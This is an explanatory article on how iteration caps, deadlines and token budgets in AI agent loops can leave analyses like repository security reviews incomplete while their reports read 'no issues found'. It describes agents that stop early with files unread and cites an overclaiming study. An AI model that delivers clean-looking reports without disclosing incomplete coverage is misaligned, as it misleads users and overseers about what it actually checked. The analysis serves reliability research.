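# Iteration Caps and Timeouts in AI Agent Loops, and How Incomplete Analyses Come to Look Clean

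## The agent loop and the limits placed on it

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that carries out its requests, such as opening a file, running a command or searching a database. The agent works through a task by making many requests in a row. Developers use agents to write code, answer questions about large collections of documents and check programs for security defects. Because an agent can in principle make requests forever, developers usually limit the number of steps, duration or cost of a run. A limit can stop an agent before it has looked at all the material, as can several other things, and the user may see no sign of this in the result.

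Suppose a developer asks an agent to check a repository, the folder that holds a project's source code, for security defects. The agent lists the repository's 100 files, opens 54 and reports "no issues found". Most readers would take that to cover the whole repository, although the agent has no basis for it beyond the 54 files. A report with no findings is a clean report. This one's coverage, the share of the material in scope that the agent examined, is 54 per cent. The report would read the same whether the other 46 files were harmless or contained the project's one serious defect. Readers also can't tell from it why the agent stopped at 54. An agent may stop there because of a cap on the number of steps, but it can also do so with no cap or time limit.

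### The loop, step by step

The model itself only produces text. Everything else is the work of the harness, the software around the model that runs the loop, executes the tools, applies the limits and delivers the report. A simple harness looks roughly like this:

```
 1  history = [instructions, task]
 2  iterations = 0
 3  while iterations < CAP and clock() < DEADLINE and tokens() < BUDGET:
 4      reply = call_model(history, timeout = MODEL_TIMEOUT)
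 5      iterations = iterations + 1
 6      history.append(reply)
 7      if reply has no tool requests:
 8          return reply.text, "finished"
 9      for request in reply.tool_requests:
10          history.append(run_tool(request, timeout = TOOL_TIMEOUT))
11  return last_text(history), "limit reached"
```

In the example, the first reply asks for a list of files. The harness runs that tool (line 10), adds the 100 file names to the history and calls the model again. The next reply asks for the contents of one or more files, the harness adds those too, and so on. At every call, the model receives only this history, which consists of the task, its own earlier replies and the tool results so far. The loop ends normally at line 7, when a reply contains no tool request. *Harnesses & the Agent Loop*, a teaching page from Florida Atlantic University, reduces this loop to six lines of code, which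 repeat as long as the model's last reply was a tool request.

Strands Agents' *Agent Loop*, the documentation of a framework for building agents, uses a security check as its worked example. The model asks for the directory listing, reads the main application file, then reads the database module and finds that the code pastes user input straight into database queries. It searches for other places that call the faulty function, gets 12 results and writes its report. Two of its five model calls opened a file. The example explains the mechanism well, but it also shows that the normal ending depends little on how much of the code the model has read. The run ends once the model has enough for an answer, and no step compares the files opened with the files listed.

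Line 7 also does not guarantee that the loop ends. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, point out that an exit that depends on the model's output is not a deterministic bound, since the model may keep requesting tools. They scanned the code of 6,549 publicly available agent projects and confirmed 68 loops without an effective bound, in 47 projects. That is under one per cent of the projects, though their scanner can only find loops whose structure is visible in the source code. Some of the risk comes from where a limit is placed. For instance, a cap on an inner agent does not stop an outer loop from repeatedly restarting that agent.

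### What each limit counts

An iteration, which many developers call a turn, is one model call together with the tool calls it requests. The iteration cap is the maximum number of iterations in a run. Anthropic's *agent loop*, the documentation for its agent-building kit, gives a four-turn example in which the agent runs a project's tests, reads two files, edits the code and reruns the tests, and then writes its closing message. The closing message also counts as a turn, so with a cap of three the developer would get the repair but no final answer. Because one turn can open several files, as the second does here, an agent that opens one file per turn will cover much less under the same cap than an agent that opens five.

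Sources define a turn differently, and some limits count messages instead, so a "limit of 30" means little without its unit. GitHub's *agent loop* also defines a turn as one model call and its consequences. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), an account of OpenAI's coding agent, uses the word for everything between a user's message and the final answer, which may include hundreds of tool calls. *Setting Limits*, a manual page for the UK AI Security Institute's testing software Inspect, describes separate limits for turns and messages, because a single turn often produces several messages.

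A deadline limits a run's total elapsed (wall-clock) time, including time the agent spends waiting for an overloaded model provider or for a person to approve a command. Inspect also offers a working limit, which excludes such waiting. UK AISI warns that the measured working time can be too low and that a run can last much longer than its working limit, and advises developers to set an ordinary time limit as well. Its example sets a working limit of 10 minutes and a time limit of 30 minutes.

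A per-call timeout limits the elapsed time of a single model or tool call. It guards against calls that never return. In the pseudocode above, the harness checks the clock only at line 3, between iterations. If a tool hangs at line 10 and has no timeout, the program never returns to line 3, and the deadline has no effect. UK AISI notes that commands in a sandbox, the isolated environment in which an agent runs code, can hang indefinitely. Its example limits each command to 3 minutes within a 15-minute run.

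The Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting models to tools, contains a similar rule. Model Context Protocol (2025) recommends a timeout for every request. The July 2026 text, *Cancellation* (Model Context Protocol, 2026), allows software to restart the timeout whenever a tool reports progress, but recommends a maximum that applies regardless of progress. Neither document requires these limits. A timeout also needs a way to interrupt the call. In Strands Agents, a tool that ignores the cancellation signal runs to completion, and the harness handles the cancellation afterwards.

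A token budget limits how many tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, a run may process or produce. UK AISI describes a budget that counts all tokens by default and that developers can restrict to the model's output. The choice matters because the harness sends the history back to the model at every call. Bolin acknowledges that in his company's agent, the amount of data sent grows quadratically over a conversation. Under a budget that counts input, a call late in a run therefore uses far more tokens than one at the start, and the files last in the agent's order are the most likely to go unread. Some harnesses set the budget in money. Anthropic compares spending with the cap only after a reply has arrived, so a run can exceed the cap by the cost of that reply, plus whatever any helper agents still running spend before they stop.

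The context window is the largest amount of text that a model can handle in one call. It is also measured in tokens, but it is a property of the model. When the history approaches that size, many harnesses shorten it rather than end the run. This is called compaction, and it typically replaces older messages with a summary.

Finally, the environment the loop runs in, such as a build server or a hosting platform, sets an outer limit that does not appear in the pseudocode. GitHub allows a job 6 hours on its own machines. On machines that customers run themselves, it allows 5 days, after which it terminates the job and the job fails. AWS allows a function on its Lambda service 15 minutes. In September 2026, AWS (2026) announced a limit of 90 minutes for some calls on one variant of the service, but the limit is still 15 minutes when the caller waits for the answer. An agent with no deadline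 of its own is still subject to the platform's, and its developer may not have written code to handle it.

Most runs have several limits at once. The limit a run reaches first is the binding limit, and raising the others has no effect on that run.

### An early step cap

Limits of this kind date back at least to *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), which described the alternation of reasoning and tool use that many of today's frameworks have adopted. Its agent, built on Google's model PaLM-540B, answered questions using three actions: search for a Wikipedia page, look up a string on that page, and finish with an answer. The agent could take up to 7 steps on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one passage, and up to 5 on FEVER, a set of claims to verify.

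In one version of the system, an agent that had no answer after the last step switched to a method without tools. The model reasoned through the question from memory many times (21 in the standard setting), and the system used the most frequent answer. On HotpotQA, this combination got 35.1 per cent of answers exactly right, compared with 27.4 per cent for the loop alone and 33.4 per cent for the fallback alone.

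Yao and colleagues capped runs at 7 steps on HotpotQA and 5 on FEVER because more steps did not improve the results. Among the runs that ended in a correct answer, only 0.84 per cent on HotpotQA and 1.33 per cent on FEVER had used every step. They also found that the model often got stuck repeating its earlier thoughts and actions, and extra steps do not help such a run.

These numbers don't apply to a file-by-file security check, where the work grows with the number of files. A HotpotQA question needs only a handful of passages, however large Wikipedia is. The fallback doesn't apply either, because a model may well reproduce a Wikipedia fact from its training data but can't do the same for a private file it never opened. An answer from the fallback also has the same form as an answer from the loop, which is harmless on a benchmark but would matter a great deal in an audit.

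### How a run ends

Normally, the model ends the run by replying without a tool request. Bolin describes this final message as the signal that the agent's work is complete, and adds that it may also be a question to the user. The harness can detect only that the model has stopped requesting tools. According to Anthropic, a loop without limits continues until the model finishes on its own, which is fine for well-defined tasks but can take a long time on open-ended ones.

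A limit may also truncate the run, ending it before the agent has finished. The harness is still running and can record what happened. Anthropic's kit returns an error result with no final text, using separate labels for the iteration cap and the budget. Inspect treats the same event as an early exit and passes any existing output on for scoring.

The last possibility is that the process dies because the program crashes, the machine shuts down or an outer limit kills it. Line 11 of the pseudocode then never runs. After a session crash, Anthropic's kit still emits a final error, although the cost figures in it may read zero. If the hosting platform kills the harness outright, there may be no final error, and only what the agent had already saved survives.

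A run's stop reason is the machine-readable record of why it ended. Developers who rely on it need to check which event each field describes. In Anthropic's kit, the "subtype" field distinguishes success from a reached limit, while the "stop_reason" field records only why the model stopped generating its last reply. A program that reads only "stop_reason" can therefore miss that a run was truncated.

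### Coverage and disclosure

The way a run ends does not settle how much the agent covered. The model may finish of its own accord after 54 files, and a limit may stop a run just after the hundredth. What the user can safely conclude depends on coverage and on whether the delivered report discloses it:

| | Coverage disclosed | Coverage not disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| **Complete** | "No issues found. All 100 files read." The reader is right to rely on it. | "No issues found." The reader assumes full coverage and is right. |
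| **Incomplete** | "No issues found in 54 files. 46 files not opened." The reader can see what is left to do. | "No issues found." The reader assumes full coverage and is wrong. |

Only the last case, silent incompleteness, is misleading, because coverage is missing and nothing delivered to the user discloses it. However, the two reports in the right-hand column are identical, so a reader who receives one of them cannot tell which it is. A stop reason in a log file does not help unless it reaches the user. Full coverage also does not prove accuracy, since an agent can open a file and miss the defect in it.

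An agent run without a deadline can still be incomplete without showing it, in at least four ways. The model may stop requesting tools while files remain unopened, which experimenters have observed in agents with budget left. An outer limit may kill the process partway through the list. A tool may hang on one file, so the agent never reaches the rest. Or earlier evidence may drop out of the model's context, for example when compaction replaces the contents of the first files with a summary that omits a suspicious line. A count of opened files would then still show 100 out of 100. Anthropic warns that compaction can also lose specific instructions from early in the conversation, which may include the instruction to check every file.

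## What a limit guarantees in theory

None of the limits in the pseudocode refers to coverage. They guarantee that the run ends, and even that guarantee has conditions.

### Why the loop needs a counter

No general method exists for checking in advance whether a given agent loop will end, so developers can't always rely on such a check instead of a limit. This is the halting problem, and the proof that it has no general solution goes back to Alan Turing's work in 1936. Suppose a program, HALTS, could take any program and any input and always correctly return whether the program would eventually stop. A programmer could then use it to write another program, CONTRARY, which takes a program's code and calls HALTS to check whether that program stops when given its own code as input. CONTRARY loops forever if the answer is "yes" and stops if the answer is "no". When CONTRARY runs on its own code,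 it therefore runs forever if HALTS says it will stop, and stops if HALTS says it will run forever. Either answer is wrong, so HALTS cannot exist.

The result rules out a test that can tell, for every program, whether it ends. We can still prove that a particular loop ends, and for most ordinary loops this is easy. It is harder for an agent loop, because its exit depends on text that a model has not yet written, and its tools often include a command line that can run any program.

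It may be impossible to determine whether a loop will ever end on its own, but anyone can find out whether it ends within 50 iterations by running it for 50 iterations. The step counter in the pseudocode starts at the cap, falls by one on every pass and cannot go below zero, so line 3 ends the loop after at most 50 passes, whatever the model writes. The cap doesn't show whether the model would have delivered its report on the fifty-first pass or gone on requesting tools forever.

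The argument holds only if nothing resets the counter and every pass ends. An outer loop resets the counter when it restarts a capped agent, and the counter does not ensure that each pass ends.

### The longest possible run

Per-call timeouts are what make each pass end. Together with the cap, they give an upper limit on the length of the run:

```
total time  ≤  N × (A × M + K × T)

N = iteration cap
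A = attempts allowed per model call      M = timeout of one attempt
K = tool calls per iteration             T = timeout of one tool call
```

A loop capped at 50 iterations can run for 21 hours and 40 minutes if each iteration allows up to 3 model attempts of 120 seconds each and 4 consecutive tool calls of up to 300 seconds each. The model can take 360 seconds per iteration and the tools 1,200, for a total of 1,560 seconds per iteration and 78,000 seconds over all 50.

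If an iteration normally takes 15 seconds, the same 50 iterations take 12.5 minutes. The worst case is 104 times longer, well beyond the 6 hours that GitHub allows a job on its own machines. So a cap with timeouts bounds the run, but the bound may be too loose to be very useful in practice.

The formula also leaves out factors that change the worst case. If the harness waits 30 seconds before each of the two retries, the worst case grows by another 50 minutes. If the four tools run in parallel, it falls to 9 hours and 10 minutes. The pseudocode also needs a limit on tool calls per iteration, because line 9 runs every request in a reply. With 20 sequential calls per iteration instead of 4, the worst case is more than three and a half days.

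A single tool without a timeout makes the bound infinite, even with a cap of one iteration, because that tool's term in the sum has no upper limit. Unlimited retries of a failing model call have the same effect.

Subagents, helper agents that the main agent starts as if they were tools, multiply the bound. Suppose each of the four tool calls starts a subagent with the same limits as its parent, and no shorter timeout applies to the call. Each call can then take 78,000 seconds instead of 300, and the worst case for the whole run is about 181 days. The number of model calls rises from 50 to 10,050, before retries. If subagents can start their own subagents, the developer also needs to limit nesting depth. Keeping the 300-second timeout on the call avoids this, but if each iteration takes 15 seconds, the timeout cuts off every subagent after 20 iterations.

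### The same settings on a slow day

A deadline for the whole run limits its length more directly. Suppose the developer adds one of 30 minutes. The pseudocode checks the clock only between iterations, so an iteration that starts just before the deadline can still use its full 1,560 seconds, and the run can last almost 56 minutes. To hold the run to 30 minutes, the harness must also interrupt any call in progress when time runs out. The figures below assume that it does.

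Take the repository of 100 files again, with an agent that opens two files per iteration. Leave aside the first request for the list of files and the writing of the report, for which a real loop has to reserve time. How much the agent reads then depends on how quickly the model provider responds:

| Seconds per iteration | Iterations finished | Time used | Binding limit | Files read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
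| 15 | 50 | 12.5 min | cap | 100 |
| 30 | 50 | 25 min | cap | 100 |
| 45 | 40 | 30 min | deadline | 80 |
| 65 | 27 | 30 min | deadline | 54 |
| 90 | 20 | 30 min | deadline | 40 |

If each iteration takes less than 36 seconds (30 minutes divided by 50 iterations), the agent reaches the cap first and the deadline has no effect. At 65 seconds per iteration, the agent has finished 27 iterations and read 54 files when the deadline arrives. The code, settings and repository are the same as on the day it read all 100.

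With the cap alone, the slow run would take 54 minutes and still reach the last file. A cap therefore keeps the amount of work roughly constant and lets the duration vary, while a deadline does the opposite. The work can still vary under a cap, since a model may open two files per turn one day and one the next. A developer who adds a deadline to protect against hung runs may not realise that coverage now depends on the provider's load. A single hung tool can also reduce coverage, because if it uses its full 300 seconds, it takes up the time of 20 ordinary iterations, or 40 files.

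### What each further turn costs

Raising the cap is the obvious remedy for unread files, but each turn costs more than the last, because the model re-reads a growing history. If the history starts at S tokens and each turn adds G, the model reads this many tokens over N turns:

```
N × S  +  G × N × (N − 1) / 2
```

If the input starts at 5,000 tokens and grows by 2,000 per turn, the fiftieth call contains 103,000. A run of 25 turns uses 725,000 input tokens and a run of 50 turns uses 2.7 million, so doubling the turns nearly quadruples the total. A budget of 1.35 million input tokens, half the full amount, covers 34 turns and 68 files, and the remaining 32 files would use more tokens than the first 68.

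In practice the price rises less steeply than this, because many providers cache the history they have already processed and charge less for it. *TurnCost* (Kumar and Pandey, 2026) recalculated the cost of 600 published coding-agent runs from two harnesses and two models. In the simulation, 98.6 per cent of input tokens came from the cache. Calculating the cost with all input at the full rate would overstate it about sevenfold, or 2.4-fold if caching works only 75 per cent as well.

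Even with the discount, cost grew faster than the number of turns, roughly as the number of turns to the power of 1.23, so doubling the turns multiplied the cost by about 2.3. The tenth of runs with the most turns had a median of 168 turns, compared with 36 for the tenth with the fewest, and its median cost was seven times as high. The number of turns explained 84 per cent of the variance in the logarithm of cost, while the average size of the tool results explained 4 per cent.

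Kumar and Pandey caution that the link is partly mechanical, because they compute cost as a sum over turns. The exponent above one is more informative because it reflects the repeated reading. Their data exclude runs that reached the iteration limit or that the harness ended early, which are the runs most relevant here. They measured cost, not elapsed time, so the exponent provides little information about deadlines.

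An agent can save turns by opening more files in each, but the tool results then get longer, and a harness may shorten them before they reach the model. Only 518 of the 56,164 tool results in these runs carried a marker for missing text. In 468 of those cases, the marker came with advice, such as to narrow the search, and the agent's next action was a narrower request 76.9 per cent of the time. After the 50 markers without advice, the agent narrowed its request 44.0 per cent of the time. Kumar and Pandey could not tell whether the agents then recovered the missing text correctly, but agents seem to respond better to a cut when the notice also tells them how to get the rest.

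### What a clean report is worth

How much should it worry a reader that an agent read 54 files and not 100? Bayes' rule, which shows how far a piece of evidence should shift a probability, gives a rough answer. Suppose that before the review there is a 30 per cent chance that the repository contains a serious defect, and that the agent never reports a defect that isn't there. A clean report then has two possible explanations. Either there is no defect, or there is one and the agent missed it:

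```
remaining risk  =  P × (1 − D) / (P × (1 − D) + (1 − P))

P = probability of a defect before the review
D = probability that the agent reports the defect if there is one
```

For D, the example uses two rates from *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026), which reports an experiment with planted defects, described in a later section. Agents reported a defect 83.2 per cent of the time when they had read all the evidence for it, and 1.8 per cent when they had not.

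At full coverage, D is 83.2 per cent, and a clean report lowers the risk from 30 per cent to about 6.7 per cent. At 54 per cent coverage, D is 0.54 × 83.2 + 0.46 × 1.8, or about 45.8 per cent, and a clean report lowers the risk only to about 18.9 per cent. A reader who assumes full coverage in the second case underestimates the risk by a factor of almost three. The remaining risk is 12.4 per cent at 80 files and 22.0 per cent at 40 files, so clean reports from the slower days in the table above look the same but lower the risk much less.

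If the report does not disclose its coverage, even a careful reader can only average over the possibilities. Suppose the reader knows that half of all runs fall on slow days, when the agent reads only 54 files. The reader should then put the remaining risk after any clean report at 13.2 per cent, which is too high for the complete reviews and too low for the incomplete ones. Disclosure also shows where the remaining risk is. After a clean report on 54 files, about five-sixths of the risk lies in the 46 files that the agent never opened, and a second run limited to those files would remove most of it.

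These numbers illustrate the size of the effect and are not estimates for any real repository. The 30 per cent is invented, and the two rates come from five demanding review tasks. The calculation also assumes that the repository has at most one defect, that all the evidence for it is in one file, and that this file is equally likely to be any of the 100.

The assumption that the evidence sits in a single file matters most. In the experiment, the evidence for a defect could span several files, and Smyth and colleagues counted it as read only if every relevant line had reached the agent. If a defect is visible only from two files together, an agent that has read a random 54 of 100 files has about a 29 per cent chance of having read both, and the remaining risk rises to 24.2 per cent. An agent that opens the most suspicious files first, however, may cover much more than 54 per cent of the risk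 with 54 files. If that order gave it an 80 per cent chance of having read the evidence, the remaining risk would be 12.4 per cent. The 1.8 per cent rate matters little. It may be lower for wholly unread evidence, because the group it was measured on includes cases in which the agent had read part of the evidence, but setting it to zero raises the remaining risk only from 18.9 to 19.1 per cent.

### Loop bounds in program verification

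Engineers who verify software faced a version of this problem long before agents existed. Bounded model checking examines all possible runs of a program, but only up to a fixed number of steps. CBMC, a bounded model checker for C programs, does this by unwinding loops. With a bound of five, it replaces a loop with five copies of the loop's body, each of which runs only if the loop would still be running at that point. CBMC can often determine automatically how many copies it needs. According to Diffblue's *CProver manual*, this may fail when the number of iterations depends heavily on the data, and some loops have no upper bound at all. In those cases, the user sets a bound by hand.

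If the bound is too small, CBMC can miss defects that appear only in later iterations. A check called an unwinding assertion detects this. After the last copy of the loop body, the tool inserts a statement that the loop's condition is now false and tries to prove it. If some possible run would continue past the bound, the proof fails and the user learns that the bound was too small. If the statement holds for every loop, the bounds are sufficient, and a finding of no defects does not depend on them. Diffblue describes the check as an option that the user switches on.

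It is easy to set the bound too low. In Diffblue's example, a loop that runs 100 times needs a bound of 101, because the program has to test the condition once more to exit. Similarly, an agent that reads 100 files at two per turn needs 50 turns to read them, plus one to list the files and one to write the report, so it needs a cap of 52.

Tools differ in how they handle runs that exceed the bound. Kani checks Rust programs, and its tutorial *Loops, unwinding, and bounds* has an exercise with an array of at most 10 elements. With a bound of 10, Kani reports a failed unwinding assertion and marks many of the other properties as "undetermined". Raising the bound to 11 removes that failure and reveals the program's actual defect.

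The Certora Prover, a verification tool for blockchain programs, has an "optimistic" mode that ignores every run that would exceed the bound. Certora's *Loop Unrolling* gives the example of a false rule whose violation takes five or more iterations to appear. The rule passes in optimistic mode, while in normal mode the user gets a warning that it might not hold. Certora warns that optimistic mode may hide bugs but considers it useful in practice, for example to confirm that a function behaves as documented when the number of iterations is not what is being checked.

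A harness that truncates a run and reports "no issues found" is in effect working in optimistic mode, but nobody chose that mode and the documentation doesn't warn about it. The pseudocode already returns the information needed to avoid this. Its "limit reached" result at line 11 corresponds to a failed unwinding assertion, which means the loop would have continued without the limit.

However, this catches only truncated runs. If the model stops requesting tools after 54 files, the loop's own condition for ending is met, and a check modelled directly on the unwinding assertion would pass. A repository review should instead end by checking that every file in scope has been opened. This check fails if any file was missed, whether a limit or the model ended the run. Even when it passes, it shows only that the agent opened each file in that run, whereas the unwinding assertion in CBMC covers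 every possible run of the program.

### Anytime and contract algorithms

Verification tools treat a bound that is too small as a fault. In the 1980s, planning researchers instead studied how to get the most out of a computation that may have to stop early. *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning* (Dean and Boddy, 1988) describes a robot that has to recognise objects on a conveyor belt before they reach the end. The longer the robot analyses an image, the more likely it is to classify the object correctly, but the time available varies from object to object. A procedure that takes a fixed time and gives no result until it finishes would often be useless to the robot.

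An anytime algorithm, as originally proposed, has three properties. The computer can suspend and resume it with almost no overhead, can stop it at any moment and still get an answer, and gets answers that improve predictably with the time spent. A performance profile plots the quality of the answer against that time.

Under the previous example's assumptions, the file review has such a profile. At 15 seconds an iteration, the probability that the agent has caught the defect rises in a straight line from 1.8 to 83.2 per cent over 12.5 minutes, then stays level. This resembles one of the shapes Dean and Boddy analyse, linear improvement up to a ceiling. At 65 seconds an iteration, the probability rises less than a quarter as fast. A reader needs to know the report's coverage to place the report on the profile.

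A simple agent loop may not be an anytime algorithm. If the deadline arrives in the middle of a review, the harness returns the last text the model wrote, which may be only a remark about which file to open next. *Real-Time Robot Deliberation by Compilation and Monitoring of Anytime Algorithms* (Zilberstein, 1994) distinguishes interruptible algorithms from contract algorithms, and this distinction fits the case better. An interruptible algorithm can stop at any time with a result as good as its profile specifies. A contract algorithm also gives better results with more time, but its total time must be set in advance, and it may produce nothing useful if stopped sooner.

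An agent that reads all the files first and writes its findings at the end is as fragile as a contract algorithm, which may produce nothing useful if it is stopped early. Unlike a contract algorithm, the agent isn't told in advance how long it has. In the pseudocode, the cap and the deadline are set only in the harness, so the model cannot plan for them, for instance by choosing which 54 files to read first, unless the developer includes them in the instructions. Giving it only the iteration cap is not enough when the deadline may come first, because 50 iterations may take 12 minutes or 54.

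Russell and Zilberstein (1991), in *Composing Real-Time Systems*, showed that any contract algorithm can be made interruptible. The computer runs it repeatedly with contracts of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on units of time, and when interrupted, it returns the result of the last contract it completed. If the unit is a minute, the first five contracts end after 1, 3, 7, 15 and 31 minutes. An interruption at 30 minutes is almost the worst case, because the 16-minute contract is one minute short of completion and the computer has to return the result of the 8-minute contract. Because it didn't know the deadline in advance, the computer took 3.75 times as long to get this result as it would have by running the 8-minute contract alone.

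*Contract Scheduling with Distributional and Multiple Advice* defines the worst case, called the acceleration ratio, as the largest value that the elapsed time divided by the length of the longest completed contract can approach. Just before the contract of length 2^(k+1) ends, the elapsed time is almost 2^(k+2) − 1, and the longest completed contract has length 2^k. The elapsed time is therefore less than four times the length of that contract, however late the interruption comes.

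Doubling is the best choice. If each contract is c times as long as the one before, the ratio approaches c² / (c − 1), which is 4.5 for c = 1.5, 4 for c = 2 and 4.5 again for c = 3. Zilberstein, Charpillet and Chassaing (1999), in *Real-Time Problem-Solving with Contract Algorithms*, proved that no other sequence of contracts on a single processor does better either, and *Contract Scheduling with Distributional and Multiple Advice* (2024) gives the same optimum of 4. More processors reduce the penalty. Bernstein, Perkins and colleagues (2002), in *Scheduling Contract Algorithms on Multiple Processors*, derived the best possible ratio for m processors:

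```
(m + 1)^((m + 1) / m)  /  m
```

This gives 4 for one processor, about 2.6 for two and about 1.9 for four, and it approaches 1 as the number grows.

For an agent, the construction would mean running a quick review of the whole repository, then one twice as long, and so on, while the harness keeps the last complete report. The guarantee depends on a longer contract never giving a worse result. That may not hold for agents, for example when a longer run triggers compaction and the model loses evidence from the first files. In the theory, a contract is also a fixed amount of time, but a developer can often set only the number of iterations.

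The factor of four arises because each run starts again from nothing. Bernstein and colleagues note that some algorithms can save information from one contract and use it to speed up the next. A file-by-file review can do this easily if the harness stores the findings for each file as soon as the agent has examined it. An interruption then loses only the work on the file in progress. Defects that appear only when the agent compares several files are harder to handle this way, and for them a complete but shallow first pass may still be worth the time it takes.

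## What agent software does when a limit is reached or missing

The pseudocode returns the model's last text together with the words "limit reached", so the calling program can tell a truncated run from a finished one. Some agent frameworks instead raise an exception, an error that halts the calling program unless its developer has written code to handle it. Others return a typed stop reason, a field limited to a fixed set of values. Still others return ordinary text where the finished report would be, which makes a truncated run harder to detect. This text may be a standard sentence or a last answer that the harness prompts the model to write.

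OpenAI's Agents SDK raises a `MaxTurnsExceeded` exception when a run exceeds its turn limit, as Hou and colleagues note. LangGraph, the LangChain company's tool for describing an agent as a graph of steps, also raises an exception, which LangChain's *GraphRecursionError* explains as a protection against infinite loops. An older LangChain executor returns ordinary text instead. Strands Agents has a separate stop reason for each of its three limits. The loop in IronClaw, an open-source personal assistant, returns `Response` with text when the model finishes and `MaxIterations` without text when it runs out of turns. ActiveViam, which makes the data-analysis platform Atoti, sets a deadline for each question in its chat and reports a timeout when it passes.

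| Software | Limits on a run | What the caller receives at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| LangChain, older executor (0.3) | 15 iterations by default; optional deadline | A fixed sentence as normal output, or a last answer from the model |
| LangChain, model-call limit (2026) | Off by default | A closing message in the conversation, or an exception if the developer chooses it |
| LangChain, LangGraph (August 2025) | 25 steps by default | An exception |
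| OpenAI Agents SDK (2026) | Turn cap | An exception |
| Anthropic's agent kit | Iteration cap, spending cap | An error result without a final text, labelled by limit |
| Strands Agents (July 2026) | Turns, total tokens, output tokens; all optional | A stop reason for each limit |
| UK AISI's Inspect | Turns, messages, tokens, elapsed time, working time | An early exit; any existing output goes on to scoring |
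| ActiveViam, Atoti chat | Deadline; guards against repeated and failing tool calls | A timeout report; the partial answer leaves the history |
| IronClaw (0.24.0) | 50 iterations by default; no time limit in the loop's settings | `MaxIterations`, without a text |

Among frameworks for teams of agents, CrewAI offers an iteration cap and AutoGen offers termination conditions. By default, the loop in Strands Agents has no cap.

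### Limits that end in ordinary text

When LangChain's older executor reaches a limit, by default it returns the sentence "Agent stopped due to iteration limit or time limit." The code puts this sentence in the `output` field and returns it in the same type of object, and through the same function, as a finished answer. No other field marks the run as truncated. The executor also omits the agent's intermediate steps by default, so the caller receives nothing the agent found in its 15 iterations. LangChain's *early_stopping_method* lists the same default for langchain-classic, the package that now contains the old executor.

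A person who reads the sentence knows that the run stopped early, though not which of the two limits stopped it. A program may not detect the early stop. Suppose a build server blocks a release if it finds the words "high severity" in the output. The sentence doesn't contain them, so the release goes ahead as it would after a clean report.

With the other setting, "generate", an early stop is harder to detect, even for a person. The executor adds a line to the history saying that a final answer based on the previous steps is now due, and calls the model once more. The line doesn't mention the limit or any unfinished work. If the agent has spent one iteration listing the 100 files and then opened one file in each of the remaining 14, the model now writes a report on 14 files in the usual format. It might mention the other 86, since their names are in its history, but the harness doesn't prompt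 it to or check whether it did. The extra call also comes after the last time check, so the run can exceed a deadline by the length of that call.

LangChain's current framework handles limits through middleware, optional components that run around the model and tool calls. *ModelCallLimitMiddleware* sets no limit by default. When a developer sets one, the default behaviour at the limit is "end", which finishes the run without an exception. In a copy of LangChain's test code hosted by Supermodel Tools, a test with a limit of one model call checks that the caller gets the user's message, the model's reply, the tool result and then a message, in the model's role, saying that the run exceeded the limit. A program that displays only the last message would show this notice, but one that extracts findings from that message would find none.

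The limit on tool calls works differently. By default, LangChain blocks calls beyond the limit, returns an error message for each and lets the model continue. If a developer allows 54 calls to the file-reading tool and the model requests 100, the last 46 fail, the model writes its report, and the run ends normally. The harness records that the model finished, so it may have no exception or stop reason to pass on. The errors are in the message history, where a program can find them if its developer wrote it to check.

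Atoti has a similar guard. After a set number of failed tool calls, it refuses further ones and tells the model to answer with what it has. In IronClaw, if the model's output limit cuts off a reply that contains tool requests, the loop discards those requests. After three such replies with no complete tool request in between, it also stops tool use and switches the model to text only. The next reply can then come back as `Response`, the same outcome as for a completed task. The reliability of a typed stop reason therefore depends on the harness's rule for assigning it.

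Some failures that don't involve the agent's own limits also look like success. LangChain warns that model providers report a refusal as a successful response, so a run in which the model declines the task appears to succeed unless the developer adds a component that detects refusals. LangChain also has an optional component that retries failed model calls. If the last attempt fails, this component by default turns the failure into a message attributed to the model. That message contains no tool request, so a loop like the one in the pseudocode would accept it as the final answer.

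Developers have a reason to avoid exceptions, which can destroy useful work. In the LangChain forum thread *What does recursionLimit actually count in createAgent?*, nirgi wanted to stop an agent before it reached LangGraph's limit, because the exception returns none of the partial results to the caller. Another member, pawel-twardziak, suggested several remedies, including a custom 30-second deadline that adds the message "Stopping: 30s deadline reached." and exits the loop normally. He presented it as an advantage that downstream programs still see a completed run. That may suit a chat assistant, whose user reads the message, but in a file review it removes the one signal that distinguishes a run that covered 54 files from one that covered all 100.

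### What a limit of 25 allows

nirgi's original question was how a run with 17 model calls and 60 tool calls could pass under a limit of 50. LangGraph counts neither. It counts super-steps, which are rounds of its scheduler, and all the tool calls that the model requests in one reply run in a single round. According to pawel-twardziak, who worked this out from the source code of the JavaScript version, a model call takes one super-step and the round of tools after it takes another. Some middleware adds further steps before or after each model call:

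```
super-steps  =  1 + B + N × (b + 1 + a) + (N − 1) + A

N = model calls
b, a = middleware steps before and after each model call
B, A = middleware steps at the start and end of the run
```

Without such middleware, N model calls use 2 × N super-steps, so a limit of 25 allows 12 calls. In the repository review, one call lists the files, ten read two files each, and one writes the report, so the agent reads 20 files. If the developer adds one component that runs before every model call, perhaps to remove personal data, each call uses three super-steps. The limit then allows 8 calls, six of which read 12 files in total. A full review needs 52 calls, which use 104 super-steps without the component and 156 with it.

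The 25 figure comes from LangGraph's August 2025 documentation, and a LangChain reference page from July 2026 still refers to it as the default. That page describes a component that rejects any limit below 25 and uses the next configured value or the default instead. A developer who sets a limit of 10 to keep costs down would therefore get a higher one than intended.

Conversely, a raised limit may not take effect after deployment. In *Increasing recursion limit on deployment*, rkauf reported that a limit of 100 worked on a local machine, but the same program still stopped at 25 on LangChain's hosting service. Setting the environment variable meant to change the limit did not help. In the file review, the agent would cover 20 files instead of 96. This is a single user's report, and the developer noticed the problem because LangGraph raised an exception. If the harness had returned text at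 the limit instead, a test on the developer's machine would have given no warning.

### Deadlines that developers add themselves

LangChain's older executor has a deadline setting that is off by default. As in the pseudocode, its synchronous version checks the clock only between iterations, so the deadline can't interrupt a hung call.

The limits in Strands Agents don't include a deadline. Its documentation shows how to build one with a timer that calls `cancel()` after 30 seconds. The run then ends with the stop reason "cancelled", the same one the caller gets if the user presses a stop button or the connection drops, so the developer has to record separately that time ran out. In the Python version, a cancellation that arrives while the model is writing also discards the partial output, so a deadline that falls during the final report can discard all of it, even if the agent had read every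 file.

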